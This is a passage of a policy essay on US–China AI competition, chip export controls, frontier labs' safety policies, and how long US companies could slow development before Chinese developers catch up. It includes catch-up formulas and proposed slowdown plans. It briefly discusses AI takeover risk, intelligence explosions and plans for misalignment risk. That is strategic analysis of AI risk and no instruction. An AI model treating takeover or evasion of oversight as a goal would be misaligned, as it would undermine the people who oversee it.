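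AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may have been idle in 2025, partly because state-owned companies had bought them and managed their data centres badly. A developer may therefore lack a large, reliable cluster even though many chips in the country are unused. Beijing has also caused part of China's chip shortage. Roughly 600,000 H200s are awaiting its approval in Hong Kong, and they would add about 30 per cent to the stock China had at the end of 2025.

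The gap between American and Chinese models has not clearly widened after American rules tightened or narrowed after they loosened. DeepSeek's R1 appeared 15 months after the rules of October 2023, by which time their effect should have begun to show. The gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence narrowed in June 2026, two months before the first H200s approved under the looser policy reached mainland China. Old stocks, smuggling and rented chips may have hidden the effect of the rules. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that chip controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, though they might have made it harder to serve those models to many users.

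### Off the frontier or some months behind

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. By Amodei's fourfold figure, that should put American models about 17 months ahead. A lead of seven or eight months would correspond to a ratio of only 2.2 to 2.5. National totals are a rough guide to how much compute each developer has, but dividing China's chips among five developers, compared with three at the American frontier, would make the predicted gap even longer. Either Chinese developers make up about half of their disadvantage through distillation, published research and efficient methods, or compute matters less than the formula implies.

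Selling China as many chips as it wanted could nevertheless make a large difference. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would raise China's total compute to 2.5 times its level at the end of 2025, a gain worth about eight months by the formula. Even if the actual gain were half as large, it would remove about half of the present American lead. The controls may therefore explain a substantial part of the gap between American and Chinese models, and perhaps why no Chinese developer has taken first place.

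Stricter controls would probably lengthen the lead less than their supporters hope. Anthropic cites a study that estimates that the American advantage in compute would be about 11 to 1 if Washington closed the loopholes. The formula converts that advantage into a lead of 21 months, within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic considers possible. But if Chinese developers kept making up half of their disadvantage, the lead would be nine or ten months. Reaching Anthropic's range would require stopping most distillation as well as closing the loopholes.

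A follower whose compute stays at a constant ratio to the leader's remains a constant number of months behind, so keeping China off the frontier for good would require a compute advantage that kept growing. If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips, and Huawei's output fell from 4 to 1 per cent of Nvidia's between 2026 and 2028, their delay would eventually grow by another year under the formula. Restricting them to Huawei's chips would mean ending smuggling, foreign rentals and licensed sales all at once.

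## How the leading US companies have behaved while ahead

With a lead of seven or eight months over China, the American companies have some room to slow down. According to the tempo objection, they will race one another anyway. Scores, release dates and spending show how fast they have moved, and two of the companies have published safety policies that depend partly on what rivals do.

### How close the leaders are

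First place on the Epoch Capabilities Index moved between companies four times in 2025, according to Epoch AI's list of record-setting models. Google took it from OpenAI on 31 March with Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost it 16 days later to OpenAI's o3. Google led again from 18 November, with Gemini 3 Pro, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days later. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on 9 June 2026. By mid-September OpenAI led again. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164.

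OpenAI held first place on the index for all but 39 days between the start of 2025 and 9 June 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that models held it for a median of about seven weeks, but that count includes cases of one OpenAI model replacing another. Only nine of the record-setting models on Epoch AI's list took first place from a different company.

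The next table converts the scores into months, using the 14 points a year by which the frontier has risen since September 2024.

| Date | Leader | Next US company | Its distance behind | Best Chinese developer's distance behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of January 2025 | OpenAI | Google | 5.6 months | 2.5 months (DeepSeek) |
| End of August 2025 | OpenAI | xAI | 2.6 months | 4.5 months (Alibaba) |
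| End of December 2025 | OpenAI | Google | 1.7 months | 7.4 months (DeepSeek) |
| Start of August 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | 0.7 months | 4.4 months (Moonshot AI) |

The top two American companies drew closer together throughout this period. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, or two and a half months, so the order of the top two in 2026 is very uncertain. In early August 2026, third place went to Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored higher than any model Google had released by then.

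Other rankings also put the leading American companies close together but disagree about the order. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own index, put Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra in September, with Meta third. Stanford HAI (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of one another in March, in a ranking based on human votes between pairs of answers. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 per cent of the time.

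### Releases, scores and spending

OpenAI released six successors to GPT-5 in the eleven months to July 2026, one every eight weeks on average. Anthropic took almost 15 months to follow Claude 3 Opus with Opus 4, then released six more Opus models in the next 14 months. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day, and Claude Opus 4.5 came out six days after Gemini 3 Pro.

More frequent releases can mean smaller improvements, so scores measure the pace of progress better than release frequency does. Epoch AI found that frontier scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Progress was slowest in the year after March 2023, when GPT-4 was far ahead of all other models. Claude 3 Opus, which overtook it, scored only 0.3 points higher.

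That year fits the theory that a company far ahead of its rivals relaxes. But GPT-4 may instead have stayed in front for so long because nobody, including OpenAI, yet knew how to build something much better.

The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during the surge of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

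### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

Public scores leave out the models that companies use internally. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, placed staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

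Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

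The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is hard to see in public models alone (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*, 2026). Apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos, those models have improved at about the same pace as before. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

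Whatever the exact figure, Anthropic sped up while it was months ahead of China. METR studied only Anthropic, so its report can't show whether OpenAI and Google sped up as much.

### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards in response to a competitor. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* considers the case in which "another frontier AI model developer" releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protections. The company reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. If it can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its requirements, but only if

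- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it announces the change publicly, and
- its safeguards remain "more protective than the other AI developer" and it shares information to prove this.

These conditions make the clause narrower than some of the criticism implied. OpenAI could lower its standards in response to a careless rival, but not to the rival's level. The framework doesn't mention the rival's nationality, so an American company could trigger the clause as easily as a Chinese one.

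Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had previously promised to pause training or delay release if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever other companies did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise, citing a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

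In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed the change partly on rivals, but also on the political climate in Washington, tests that could not settle whether a model was dangerous, and security standards that no company could meet alone. An executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

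The new policy still contains two promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, a category that Anthropic ties to AI that dramatically speeds up research. Their conditions depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a "significant lead" |
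| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |

The promise to delay while in the lead is close to what supporters of the few-actors argument want. But OpenAI was within weeks of Anthropic in the summer of 2026, so this promise would not have applied even if there had been no Chinese companies. Export controls could do more to support the promise to match careful competitors. One reckless developer at the frontier is enough to cancel that promise, and having fewer developers there makes a reckless one less likely.

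In November 2026, Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, but leaves the decision to Anthropic.

Competition can also raise standards. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Anthropic still promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor that finds a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

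### Models that companies held back

Anthropic withheld a valuable product in April 2026 despite close competition. It announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, but did not immediately release the model to the public. Partners in a programme called Project Glasswing used it first, to find and repair flaws in their own software. According to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

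OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests and released it on 5 August. Chinese developers had the strongest open-weight models at the time, so this delay also came while OpenAI was behind.

Restricting a release is easier than slowing research. Anthropic could keep using Mythos internally, and METR's estimate covers the months when the public could not use it. Neither case shows a company letting a rival narrow the capability gap.

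There is also evidence that OpenAI has become less cautious. It spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, The Decoder cited reports that the company had since shortened its safety reviews considerably. OpenAI's lead shrank over the same period, which fits the tempo objection, but automated testing may also have made reviews quicker.

### Where the chips denied to China went

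The tempo objection is stronger if chips that China cannot buy end up with American developers. This became a subject of lobbying in Congress in September 2025, in a dispute over the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them abroad. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) reported that the bill's supporters argued American companies faced shortages.

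Nvidia denied this, telling Tom's Hardware that its foreign sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything" (*'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill*, 2025). CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* agreed that there was no shortage, though it relied partly on Nvidia's own statement. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, urged senators to drop the measure, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*. Congress left it out of that year's defence law, but the January 2026 export rule gives American buyers some of the same protection.

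Each side's position weakens its own case elsewhere in the debate. If Nvidia was right, export controls did not give American developers more chips, so they could not have sped up the race that way. If the bill's supporters were right, restricting exports does give American developers more compute, as the tempo objection assumes.

The first large test favours Nvidia. When the government halted sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. American developers evidently wanted few of these chips, which were designed to stay below an export limit. The H200 is more useful to them, so banning H200 exports while memory is scarce might well send more chips to American buyers.

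Even then, the effect would probably be small. The United States already has about 12 million H100-equivalents. If American developers received all of the roughly 880,000 chips that officials had licensed for China, and each counted as one H100, their stock would grow by 7 per cent. This would bring their progress forward by about 18 days, according to the formula based on Amodei's fourfold figure. Receiving all 3.4 million chips in the licence applications would bring it forward by about two months.

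### After DeepSeek's R1 and after changes in the rules

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On Epoch AI's index, it scored higher than any model Google, Anthropic or xAI had released, and only OpenAI had models that scored higher. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring some releases forward. This is direct evidence that a Chinese competitor can speed up an American one, and supports the case for keeping China further behind.

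The releases are harder to interpret. The same four American companies released four models on Epoch AI's list in the ten weeks before R1 and seven in the ten weeks after. But new models take months to develop, and OpenAI had already announced o3 and o3-mini in December. OpenAI's o1 also led the index until 31 March, a longer lead than any other model has had since GPT-4.

An American competitor had a similar effect at the end of the year. About two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. OpenAI seems to respond to any competitor that threatens its position, whether American or foreign.

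During 2025, Chinese developers fell from 2.5 to 7.4 months behind the leader, while the next American company went from 5.6 months behind to 1.7. Progress at the frontier sped up, from 11.5 points a year between o1 and GPT-5 to 14.7 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro. It should have slowed if fear of China had set the pace. The tempo objection predicts this result, but the evidence is weak because there are only two intervals and the margins of error are large.

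The timing of changes in the export rules matches the companies' pace less well. Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, and Epoch AI dates the acceleration on its index to about six months later. On another measure, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, progress sped up in October 2024, a year after the rules changed. Anthropic's more recent acceleration began around October 2025, shortly before the government loosened the rules for the H200. But deliveries to mainland China began only in August 2026, so the new rule changed little in practice for most of the period METR measured.

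The changes to the two safety policies show no clear pattern either. OpenAI added its clause the same month the government halted H20 sales. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise a month after the government opened the way for H200 sales.

### Other explanations for the pace

New methods probably account for much of the acceleration in AI progress in 2024. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and reasoning models such as o1 appear to be the reason. DeepSeek soon had its own reasoning model, so chip controls did not limit the benefits to American companies.

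Customers and investors also pushed the companies forward. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue pays for chips, and the prospect of more revenue attracts investment. Export controls may have protected some of this revenue from Chinese competitors, but Chinese open-weight models remained available to American customers throughout.

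AI itself is the most important explanation for the acceleration in 2026. METR guesses, with considerable uncertainty, that using AI in research accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the guess is right, everything else combined, including competition, would have raised the pace to only about 1.2 times the old one, rather than 1.9.

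Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, has estimated how much help is needed to double the pace of progress. Capability grows through better methods and more training compute. If methods normally provide 60 per cent of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve (2 − 0.4) ÷ 0.6, or about 2.7 times, as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that speed-up, or about sevenfold. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic employees' informal estimates are around twelve.

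This explains how Anthropic could go faster, but not why it chose to. The company could have kept developing models at the old pace and used the saved labour for far more safety research. Competition may have influenced its choice, but METR's 80 per cent figure does not measure that influence.

The history of the field can't separate the effect of American rivals from that of Chinese ones. Since 2023 several companies in each country have come close to the frontier, and all of them gained access to better methods and more money at about the same time. The tempo objection concerns a situation that has never existed, in which several American companies are level and every Chinese developer is far behind. The closest case was the end of 2025, when the best Chinese model was about seven months behind. Anthropic was already accelerating by then, with AI doing a growing share of its research.

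## How long US companies could slow down before being caught

If an agreement or a law made all the leading American companies slow down together, Chinese developers would keep going and eventually catch up. How soon would depend on the size of the American lead, how much the American companies slowed down, and whether their slowdown also slowed the Chinese developers.

### The catch-up calculation

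Let L be the lead, in months of progress at the leaders' present pace. The leaders slow to a fraction s of that pace, while the followers move at a fraction f of it. The gap shrinks by f − s each month, so the followers catch up after

L ÷ (f − s) months

If the leaders are 8 months ahead and slow to half pace (s = 0.5) while the followers continue at full pace (f = 1), the followers catch up in 16 months. The leaders make 8 months of progress in that time, so the slowdown delays them by 8 months. A complete stop would also delay them by 8 months, because the followers would catch up after 8 months. If the followers keep up their present pace whatever the leaders do, the leaders can't delay their own progress by more than their lead before being caught.

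But followers learn partly from the leaders' models and ideas, so they may slow down too. Their pace then has two parts:

f = a + b × s

Here a is the progress the followers make independently and b is the progress they make by copying. If both are 0.5, halving the leaders' pace cuts the followers' pace to 0.75, and catching up takes 32 months. The leaders gain a delay of 16 months. Whenever a and b add up to 1, the delay is L ÷ a for both a partial slowdown and a complete stop.

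Tighter export controls would reduce what followers can do independently. If a fell to 0.4, followers would need about 53 months to catch up with leaders moving at half pace. All these values are illustrative.

| Followers | Leaders keep their pace | Leaders at half pace | Leaders stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (a = 1, b = 0) | Never catch up | 16 months | 8 months |
| Half dependent (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | Never catch up | 32 months | 16 months |
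| Half dependent, fewer chips (a = 0.4, b = 0.5) | Fall further behind | 53 months | 20 months |
| Half dependent, more chips (a = 0.8, b = 0.5) | 27 months | 15 months | 10 months |

The longest times are very sensitive to the assumptions. With b at 0.5 and the leaders at half pace, lowering a from 0.4 to 0.3 increases the time before the followers catch up from 53 months to 160. If a is 0.25, they never catch up.

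Copying takes time, so a slowdown by the leaders would not slow followers immediately. If followers still had eight months of existing American work to absorb, they would keep their full pace for that long, and the 32 months would become 24. But once they caught up, they would have nothing left to copy, so their pace would drop towards *a*, and leaders moving at that pace could stay level with them.

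### The lead and the followers' pace

Seven or eight months is a reasonable value for L in the first half of 2026. scaling01 also estimated how long followers would need to reach a fixed target, which is the relevant measure if the leaders stop. If the trends of July 2026 continued, Moonshot and Zhipu would match Claude Mythos Preview in late December, 8.5 to 9 months after Anthropic announced it. Those trends include whatever the two companies gain by copying newer American models, so they might take longer to catch up if the leaders actually stopped.

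By the same estimates, Moonshot's models gain 13.8 points a year on Epoch AI's index and Zhipu's gain 16.2. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so f is roughly 1.0 to 1.2 while the leaders go at full speed. Anthropic's models have improved faster than either Chinese company's. If the whole American frontier moved at Anthropic's pace, f would be well below 1.

### How much followers copy

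Nobody has measured how f divides into a and b. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that much Chinese progress is "parasitic" on American progress. Chinese developers can see which publicly known bets succeed, such as Anthropic's investment in coding agents. They can also learn leaked secrets and train on the outputs of American models. He assumes that Chinese intelligence services have deeply penetrated the American AI companies, though he acknowledges that little public information exists on this. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

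Distillation is the easiest of these to count. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* breaks down the 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax's and Moonshot's would total 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is enough to improve a model noticeably in the later stages of training, where the open model Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens of comparable data. But according to the article, distillation is probably not crucial to the Chinese companies' abilities, and its effect is hard to express in months.

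Copying another model's answers can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a writer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that most of the large gains now come from this stage. Copied answers give the model a useful start, but DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a model can learn to reason without them. Chinese companies could also pay local experts to write examples, as American companies do, but they use American models because that is cheaper.

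Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* gives more weight to copying. It finds a deliberate effort in Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 to extract step-by-step reasoning, the most expensive ability to build. These papers show what researchers want from distillation, but not how much of a leading Chinese model's ability comes from it. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to that model but was "nothing close to the whole story".

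DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests that ideas may help companies catch up more than model outputs do. But a company that knows an idea works still has to figure out how to implement it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be odd if they could just copy American methods.

Taken together, this evidence makes a value of a between 0.5 and 0.8 more plausible than a lower one. If a and b add up to 1, an eight-month lead would then allow a delay of 10 to 16 months. To improve this estimate, *America First* proposes measuring what share of each new foreign model depends on the public abilities of American ones.

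### What chip controls add

Chips mainly affect a. If staff and experiments matter equally to research, as Cotra assumes, a developer's speed rises with the square root of its compute. Losing the smuggled chips, about a third of China's compute by Epoch AI's median estimate, would cut independent progress by 18 per cent and lower a from 0.5 to 0.41, close to the value in the table's third row.

Looser controls would give US companies less time to slow down. The three million H200s in the Council on Foreign Relations' calculation would raise China's compute to 2.5 times its level at the end of 2025 and would raise *a* from 0.5 to about 0.8. US companies could then run at half pace for 15 months instead of 32 before being caught, though the effect of these chips would fade as the rest of China's stock grew. If these assumptions are roughly right, export controls matter more to leaders who slow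 down than to leaders who don't, because when leaders slow down, followers' progress is limited mainly by their own resources.

### The delays that people have proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legally requiring companies to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts this wait at 60 to 90 days. If a company built two such models a year and all research stopped during each 90-day wait, it would move at about half its present pace, and an eight-month lead over independent followers would last 16 months. With 60-day waits, the lead would last two years. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

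Parekh also reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own and postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is a small part of the lead over China, but twice Anthropic's lead over OpenAI at the start of August, which was about three weeks. The catch-up calculation for China holds only if all the leading American companies slow down together.

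The AI Futures Project's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies move compute from capability research to serving customers and to safety research. The companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In the proposal's example, capability research falls from about two-thirds of compute to a fifth, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent.

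By the square-root rule, this would leave research at about 55 per cent of its former speed. Kokotajlo had suggested something similar in July. He thought companies spent perhaps half their compute on research, and guessed that limiting that share to 20 per cent would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. The square-root rule gives a slowdown of 37 per cent. Half speed is therefore a realistic value for s under such a limit.

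Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. In a fuller version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that companies determined to cheat could defeat their basic auditing method, but argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

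*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much time they provide for safety work. The next table compares an eight-month lead with Greenblatt's plans and two from the AI Futures Project. For each plan, it shows the highest value of a at which the lead would cover the delay, assuming a + b = 1.

| Plan | Delay, or time for safety work | Highest value of a |
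|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's Plan C: one company uses its own lead | 2 to 9 months | 1 for up to 8 months, 0.89 for 9 |
| Larsen and Dean's 15 per cent cap | About 1 year | 0.67 |
| Greenblatt's Plan B: the US government secures the time | 1 to 3 years | 0.67 for 1 year, 0.22 for 3 |
| *AI 2040*: the United States and China slow down together | About 10 years | 0.07 |

US companies could slow down for a year without being caught if followers get at least a third of their progress from copying. A three-year slowdown would require followers to get most of their progress that way. The last plan, in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and relies on an agreement with China, since no plausible lead would last that long. A delay of months may still be worthwhile. In Gan's model, lengthening the takeoff period by about ten months lowers the probability of catastrophe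 from 75 to 53 per cent.

### When to spend a lead

A leading company can use a given lead to slow down only once, so timing matters. The research notes behind *AI 2040*, summarised in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, assume that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and advise it to pause when its AI could take over both AI research and safety research. If AI had by then made safety researchers three times as productive, an eight-month pause would yield as much safety work as a two-year pause today. The company should keep part of its lead, because the AI systems that take over the research will also need time to proceed safely.

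According to the notes, an exception applies if security is poor and China advances mainly by using leaked American models and algorithms. Slowing down early is then "basically free", and American companies might match the pace that China could manage on its own.

The United States may also be able to regain a lead it loses by slowing down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much compute as China, rather than being a few months ahead in research. The United States would still have its chips after slowing down, and they will matter more as AI does more of the research, because more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments. Parrack also considers that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. If five American developers split the US compute equally, each would have less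 than twice as much as a single Chinese project with all of China's compute, so the national ratio overstates any one company's ability to regain its lead.

### Theft and faster followers

Theft of a model's weights, its trained parameters, could remove most of a lead at once. If it cut the lead from 8 months to 2, half-dependent followers would catch leaders moving at half pace in 8 months instead of 32. The thieves would still need chips to run the model and their own research to improve on it. Leaders who had slowed down would also have less to steal, and could use the time to improve their security. The risk of theft is partly a reason to use a lead sooner, since leaders can't use it for safety work once it has been stolen.

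Followers may also respond by trying harder. If Beijing put much more money into its AI companies and a rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the 32 months would shrink to 18. On Artificial Analysis's index, the leading Chinese companies have improved faster than the American ones since the autumn of 2025. scaling01 suggests that catching up may be easier than leading, and that the index tests highly visible skills that companies can train for. Both explanations imply that followers would slow down as they approached the frontier, but followers backed by a deliberate national effort might not.

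### Whether Washington would spend it

A government that values the lead for its own sake may refuse to give up any of it. In September 2026, Leicht and Singer wrote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that President Trump had shown no interest in a slowdown and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Kokotajlo expects the United States to be less willing than China to make a deal, because a country in the lead tends to think things are going well.

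He also points out that much of the American public wants strict regulation whatever other countries do. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, supporters of a slowdown can also tell Congress that slowing down would reduce the US lead by less than it appears.

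Some advocates would give up the US lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that its proposed treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but argues that racing is more dangerous. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the lead allows. He would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate with China. He would use up the lead only if that failed, by having the United States go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down.

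## Whether US law reaches every frontier developer

As of December 2026, five Chinese developers are within about a year of the three American leaders. US law can govern nearly everything the American companies do, but its power over the Chinese ones comes mainly through their American customers and suppliers. This weakens the few-actors argument that chip denial leaves only American companies at the frontier, so a US law could slow every frontier developer at once.

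### Grounds for regulating a developer

Congress can write a law about conduct anywhere in the world. But US officials can search offices, seize property and make arrests only on US territory, unless another government helps them. A country that wants to regulate a company therefore usually relies on one of three connections:

- **Location:** the company has offices, staff or data centres in the country.
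- **Nationality:** the company is incorporated there, so the country's rules follow it abroad.
- **Market access:** the company sells to people in the country, and the government can make obeying its rules a condition of selling.

| Ground | US company | Chinese company selling in the United States | Open-weight model downloaded from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Reaches offices, staff and most data centres | Reaches only US offices and rented US servers | Reaches US companies that host the model, not its developer |
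| Nationality | Reaches its foreign data centres too | Reaches only US subsidiaries | Reaches Americans who use the model, not its developer |
| Market access | Can stop sales | Can stop sales or set conditions for them | Little effect, because the developer may sell nothing |

In 2024, Congress threatened the access to the American market of ByteDance, one of the five Chinese developers. It barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold the app, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Because the law applied to American companies such as Apple and Google, the government could enforce it without help from Beijing. A similar law could bar Chinese AI services from the American market, or admit only those that passed American safety tests. But a developer willing to give up that market could keep training models in China.

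Open-weight models are even harder to regulate. The US government could forbid American cloud companies to host a Chinese model, which would affect many users. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. But a hosting ban would not remove copies from private computers, and a ban on sharing the weights might violate the constitutional protection of free speech.

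The foreign direct product rule also lets the United States deny chips to foreign developers, but denying them chips does not oblige them to test their models or report accidents. Washington could instead attach safety conditions to chip licences, much as the January 2026 rule requires Chinese buyers to screen their own customers. It would lose that influence if it banned sales completely.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

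The first American laws written for frontier developers came from the states. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties.

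New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

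| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; protect whistleblowers | Publish safety plans and transparency reports; pay towards the cost of oversight |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

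Neither law sets up a licensing system or limits how fast a company may develop AI. The fines are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum fine per violation is 0.2 per cent of that.

Both laws apply based on where a developer sells as well as where it is located, so moving to Texas would not necessarily free it from them. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. A state law would be easier to challenge if it regulated how a company trained its models in Texas rather than what it sold to Californians.

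The compute threshold creates a larger gap. Most of the Claude models of 2026 fall below it, so SB 53's duty to report on each new frontier model would not apply to them. Anthropic still has to publish a safety framework if it has trained even one model above the threshold. Chinese developers can fall below the threshold altogether. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training that model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, so SB 53 would not have covered R1 even if DeepSeek had trained it in California.

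New York's legislators tried to cover developers that copy frontier models. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version signed in December 2025 counted a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing used to make it cost more than $5 million. But a company counted as a large developer only if it had spent over $100 million training such models, so one that copied cheaply enough would have stayed below that limit.

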